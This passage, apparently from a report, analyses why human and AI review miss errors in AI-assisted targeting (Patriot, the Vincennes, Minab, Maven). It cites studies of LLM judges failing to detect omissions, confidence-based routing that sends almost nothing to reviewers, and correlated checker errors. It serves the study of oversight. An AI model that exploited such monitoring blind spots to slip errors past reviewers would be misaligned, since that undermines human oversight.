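The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found several causes, including classification rules that were too broad and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture, in which other units might have recognised the plane. The inquiry also found that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq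 or on recognising false alarms.

The crew lacked information, but they could have held their fire. According to the inquiry, the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been risky if the target had really been a missile.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It contrasted nine Iraqi missile attacks with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would produce about ten false warnings, more than the number of real attacks. This exaggerates the problem, because most flights never came near a Patriot battery, but a crew who knew the ratio would still have had good reason to doubt an isolated missile warning.

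### The correct display on the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 had better information than the Patriot crew. Kahn and colleagues write that they rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system, but the US Navy's own inquiry gives a slightly more complicated account.

The system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder signal, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One operator also reported a signal associated with Iranian fighters, which may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first considering the aircraft a threat, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

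The altitude appeared on a smaller display, but not on the large screens that the captain was watching. Somebody had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

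This case is the best evidence among these of a failure of human judgement, because the correct data was aboard and another officer reached the right conclusion. But the captain acted on what people told him about the data rather than knowingly rejecting it.

### Bad judgement or missing information

The remedy depends on which of these failed. The 2019 note from Minab didn't reach the target database, and better training wouldn't have changed that. The captain's crew misread the display he already had, so linking more databases wouldn't have helped him.

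| Case | What could have exposed the error | Whether it reached the people deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | The manifest intelligence and the chatbot's role | The analyst had both; commanders apparently learned of the chatbot only at the end |
| Minab | The 2019 note, the new walls, public listings | Apparently not |
| Barisha | Information about who was in the vehicle | Unknown |
| Lavender | Each person's intelligence file | Disputed |
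| Tornado | The wider air picture | No |
| Vincennes | Altitude and transponder readings | They were on board, but the captain received a false account of them |

At Minab and over Kuwait, where the Tornado went down, the main problem seems to have been missing information. Someone's judgement may still have been at fault. Information is often missing because somebody earlier decided not to collect it, such as a commander who skips vetting or a manager who cuts a team from ten people to one. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

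A reviewer can also notice that information is missing. The last person to look at the Minab file could not have known about the 2019 note, but could have asked when someone last confirmed what the building was. The answer, seven years ago, would have been a reason to stop. Reviewers can ask such questions without knowing the right answer. In the ship case, it would have helped to ask how the analyst knew what was in the hold. Neither question is much use to a reviewer who has only a minute or 20 seconds to decide.

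Missing information also causes errors in assessments made without AI. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Officials had checked the target against several databases, but none had the embassy's current location.

### What incidents can't show

These cases don't show that military reviewers usually fail, because the public hears about an error only when it kills or nearly kills someone and somebody talks. If an analyst notices that a chatbot has misread a manifest and deletes the paragraph, no journalist will write about it.

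Suppose that one command receives 400 wrong assessments in a year and catches 95 percent of them, while another receives 25 and catches 20 percent. Each misses 20. If one missed error in ten becomes public, newspapers will report two incidents at each command, even though the first command's reviewers are much better at catching errors.

Some errors that pass review also stay hidden. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable mistakes before the one involving the Chinese ship. Other errors may have led to strikes on people whose deaths nobody investigated, or to decisions not to act that happened to do no harm. The known cases could therefore make review look either worse or better than it is.

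Hindsight also makes the importance of the 2019 note about Minab look obvious. At the time, it may have been one of thousands of mostly unimportant notes about sites that had changed in some way. Judging how badly the reviewers did would require knowing how many other notes they had to look through and how many other mislabelled buildings they removed from the list.

An incident also cannot show what would have happened without AI. An unaided analyst might also have misread the ship's manifest, and the Belgrade case suggests that people relying on an old database can bomb the wrong building without AI. Maven's speed may still have made a difference by leaving less time to check each target, but measuring that effect would require comparing error rates at different speeds.

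Incidents are better at disproving general claims. Minab shows that several layers of human checks can miss a mislabelled school, and the Vincennes shows that people also err in ways other than trusting machines too much. Incidents also reveal particular weaknesses, like an unlinked database, that an experimenter might never have thought to test.

Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. The system records some errors that would otherwise be caught without anyone else knowing. A military could set up a similar system for AI errors that its analysts catch before anyone acts on them. The reports would not show what share of errors analysts catch, because people choose what to report and can't report errors they never noticed. NASA gives a similar warning about its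 own data.

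## Whether AI systems can do part of the checking

Nobody at Central Command could have studied every target file on the first day of the Iran war, but software could have searched them all and listed those with old satellite images. The list would have included the school in Minab, whose images were reportedly seven years old.

### What changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World, summarising Bloomberg, reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven by September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners use more open-source intelligence, such as public websites, and they review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before commanders authorise a strike.

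Maven still can't correct the authoritative target database. If it detects that a naval building has become a school, a person has to change the entry. The analyst who noticed this in 2019 also needed someone to change the entry, and nobody did.

In May, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, also told the force in a memo that its duty to protect civilians covers "every target nomination", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). A spokesman called the memo a general reminder. It may make reviewers more careful, but they would still need another way to find out that a file is out of date.

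It is too early to say whether the changes to Maven work. The Yeshiva World gives no figure for how many outdated targets the new checks have found, and O'Connor reported that, as of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

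Central Command could test the new checks without waiting for another war. It could run them on its target list as it stood on 27 February, then have people investigate a random sample of both flagged and unflagged entries. The number of other mislabelled buildings that the software found or missed would be much better evidence than whether it flagged the school, because engineers made the changes with the school in mind.

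### Comparing targets with public maps

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for a simpler check, in which software compares target records with services such as Google Maps. The software would look up each target's coordinates in public sources and alert a person whenever a building labeled as military was listed there as a school, clinic or shop. This might well have caught the error at Minab, since the school was in Iranian business listings.

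Public maps can be out of date too, and they rarely show who lives in a house. An enemy who knew about the check could list a barracks as a clinic. A mismatch is therefore a good reason for someone to look more closely, but finding no mismatch is weak evidence that a building is military.

Reviewers also need time to investigate the flags. If the comparison flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets, and each flag took 20 minutes to investigate, that would be about 17 hours of work on the first day. Civilian-harm specialists are the people best qualified to deal with such flags, but members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in an April letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had reportedly removed them from the teams that develop targets.

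### What software can look up

The map comparison suits a machine because it needs two records and a rule for when they conflict. The software doesn't have to know which record is right. Several of the port's problems are similar:

| Problem at the port | Where the evidence is | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen tide gauge | The gauge's own log | Flag a reading that hasn't changed for hours |
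| A 5 percent chance in each hour, reported as 5 percent for the evening | The assessment and the forecast | Redo the arithmetic |
| The wrong file sent to the harbour master | The approved and sent files | Compare the two |
| No mention of the gas tanker | The ship list | Look for each ship in the assessment |
| An airfield forecast used for the berths | The forecast names the airfield, but no document mentions the ridge | Flag that the places differ, but not say how much it matters |
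| A tug in dry dock | A skipper's remark at breakfast | Nothing, until somebody records it |

An ordinary program can do the first three checks and will apply the same rules every time. It can also easily search for a ship's name. Deciding whether two pages of prose omit something important about that ship requires more understanding, and a language model seems the obvious tool for that.

### AI judges and missing facts

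Fox and colleagues tested language models on this task, using medical notes of the kind that AI software drafts from consultations. A second model, called a judge, reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one that had a single error. In 298 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one.

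Removing a fact from the notes was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Later checks found that 44 percent of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact had failed.

The researchers tried eight simple judges, which differed in what they had to check, how they answered and how many times the researchers asked them. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges rated the faulty note below the complete version of the same note in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting a tie as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs, and guessing would give 50 percent.

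Clinics don't have a complete version of the same note to compare with, so a useful judge has to flag an incomplete note on its own. None of the eight judges did this well enough to be useful. Among those that answered with a score, the best flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Judges from a second model family also did much worse on missing facts than on false ones, although one of them had some success with single notes. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages did not show this gap between missing and false facts.

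Fox and colleagues then looked at five kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Effect on detecting missing facts |
|---|---|
| Tell the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy | It flagged more faulty notes, but also more complete ones |
| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | It flagged fewer notes of both kinds |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | It ranked about four more pairs in 100 correctly |
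| Add an instruction to report omissions | It flagged 26 percent of faulty notes instead of 16 percent, but still wrongly flagged 12 percent of complete ones |
| Let software search for a better prompt | On new notes, the improved prompt caught 11 of 131 omissions, and the original caught 17 |

The first two remedies mostly changed the judge's response bias, much as a memo urging the port's analysts to be suspicious would. Fox and colleagues think omissions are harder to find than false statements because they leave the model no sentence to compare with the transcript. Letting the model reason for longer helped it find missing facts, but it also got better at finding false statements, so the gap between the two remained.

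### Checking one fact at a time

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. This replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions, such as "Does the note record the allergy?"

| Method | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
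| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |

The separate checks show which fact is missing, while the single prompt produces only a score, so the reader still has to find the problem. The software that searched for better prompts produced the single prompt, which had failed in the earlier tests and worked only after the researchers gave the model room to carry out the prompt's instructions.

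When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, the judge achieved about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts afterwards lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A port that scored assessments by the percentage of checklist items they passed would have the same problem, because an assessment that omitted only the gas tanker would still score very well.

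Both methods nearly always failed when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The separate checks caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. This error could plausibly occur at the port, where the tanker might appear in a table of arrivals on page two while the recommendation on page one ignores it. A checker that only looks for a mention of the tanker would find one and miss the error.

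The methods also behaved differently on 261 notes from commercial products. At their original settings, the separate checks flagged 22 percent of the notes that earlier checking had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44 percent. Fox and colleagues attribute this to real notes being less complete throughout, and some of the flags may have been right. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32 percent of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A port would likewise have to set the threshold using its own assessments.

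Suppose that 50 of the port's 1,000 assessments leave out something important, and that separate checks work as well on the port's assessments as they did on the constructed notes. The checks would flag about 12 of the 50, along with 26 complete assessments. An assessment that passed would have a 3.9 percent chance of lacking something important, compared with 5 percent before the check. The gain is modest, but at the same price per document the checks would cost about $450 a year, and an analyst could look into the 38 flags in two or three days. The port would need a different checker for false statements, because the separate checks were worse at finding those than any of the eight simple judges.

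### Facts that are in no document

Fox's judges had a large advantage over a checker at the port because they had the transcript, which contained every missing fact. Contextual relevance often depends on facts that, like the ridge, appear in no document, so a list that software draws from the documents can't include them.

People can add to the list, however. The pilots and analysts could write a set of questions for every storm assessment:

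- Which weather station is the forecast for, and how much windier are the outer berths?
- How many tugs are working today?
- Is any ship with a dangerous cargo due?

Software could then reject any assessment that doesn't answer them. It could flag that nobody had confirmed the number of tugs since Monday and prompt the analyst to call, though it couldn't discover that a tug was in dry dock. The pilots' knowledge of the ridge would also remain in use after they retired.

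The list can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. It will also go out of date, for example if the port builds a breakwater that shelters the outer berths. An analyst who sees every question answered may think the check is finished, even if the most important fact about tonight's storm is missing from the list because it has never mattered before.

### Which cases reach a person

Instead of having software find errors, an organisation can have it decide which outputs a person should check. Some UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. The share of errors that the whole arrangement catches is then

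share of errors sent to a reviewer × reviewer's catch rate.

A reviewer who catches everything can't help with the cases that never arrive.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much this depends on technical details. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions. Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. The rule was to send a label to a person if the model's confidence score, a probability taken from its output, was below 0.99.

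The eight versions were about equally accurate, at 68 to 70 percent. But the same rule sent anywhere from 0.9 to 41 percent of the outputs to a person. Yorke's figures make it possible to work out roughly where the errors went in two of the versions:

| | Standard instructions | Model reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent to a person | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Labels that differ from the human coding | about 365 | about 378 |
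| Of those, sent to a person | about 239 | about 6 |
| Overall catch rate if people correct 80% of the errors they receive | 52% | 1% |

Under the standard instructions, the rule was useful. It sent about a third of the outputs to a person, and those contained about two-thirds of the errors. With step-by-step reasoning, the rule was almost useless, probably because Yorke's procedure read the score at a particular point in the model's output, which could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first. The score may therefore not have measured confidence in the answer.

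A newer model or a better way of reading the score might avoid this problem. But a manager who switched the model to step-by-step reasoning would have seen accuracy stay about the same and the reviewers' workload fall almost to zero, and might have welcomed both results.

Some of the "errors" are also debatable. For instance, the human coders filed one MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime. Three versions chose social welfare, and both labels are reasonable.

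Even a sound confidence score might not flag the airfield assessment for the analyst. The score could rightly be high because 10 percent is below the port's limit of 20 percent, but the analyst is unsure whether that was the right comparison.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Organisations often hope that a second checker will catch what the first one misses. Suppose that two checkers each miss 30 percent of errors. The share that gets past both is

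share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose two checkers each miss 30 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker misses 30 percent of what the first one missed, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of errors get through, or about 4 or 5 of the port's 50 wrong assessments. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker catches nothing new and 30 percent get through, or 15 of the 50. If they never miss the same error, none get through.

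The errors of Yorke's eight versions overlapped more. Each version disagreed with the human coders on about 30 percent of questions. All eight gave a label for 1,199 questions. On 191 of these, they all chose the same label, which differed from the coders' label. On another 76, they disagreed among themselves, but none matched the coders. Any two versions were therefore both wrong on at least 267 questions, or 22 percent, compared with about 9 percent if their errors were independent.

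Comparing their answers would have exposed some of the 76 but none of the 191. When all eight versions agreed, they still differed from the human coders 21 percent of the time.

All eight used the same model, so a large overlap is unsurprising. Fox's two methods also shared a judge model, but they worked differently and overlapped less. Both methods flagged 52 of the 112 consultations, only one flagged another 32, and neither flagged the remaining 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 17. Part of the overlap probably comes from omissions that are hard for any checker to catch, such as a fact that still appears under another heading.

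A model from another company may reduce the overlap, but the port shouldn't assume it will. The second model family in Fox's study was also weak at spotting missing facts, though it may not have missed the same ones. As with a second human reviewer, a checker with different information is a safer choice.

The calculation also assumes that adding a second checker doesn't change how the first one behaves. Neither Fox nor Yorke tested people working with the software's flags. But in Cymek's experiments, inspectors who could see another inspector's marks spent less time on each image. Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to reveal outdated intelligence by itself, and now that it flags inconsistencies, they have more reason to treat an unflagged target as sound.

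A small drop in the analyst's attention could cancel the benefit of adding software. Suppose the analyst alone catches 70 percent of omissions, and the port adds software that catches 25 percent, about the rate for Fox's separate checks. If their misses are independent and the analyst stays just as careful, the share of omissions that both miss falls from 30 to 22.5 percent. If the analyst relaxes and catches only 60 percent, the share is 0.75 × 0.40 = 30 percent, the same as without the software.

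The port could measure this with its planted errors. A randomly chosen half of the analysts would see the software's flags. The deputy would count how many errors got past the analyst and the software together in that group, and how many got past the analyst alone in the other. A third arrangement, in which analysts record their own verdict before seeing any flags, might keep them more attentive but would take some extra time.
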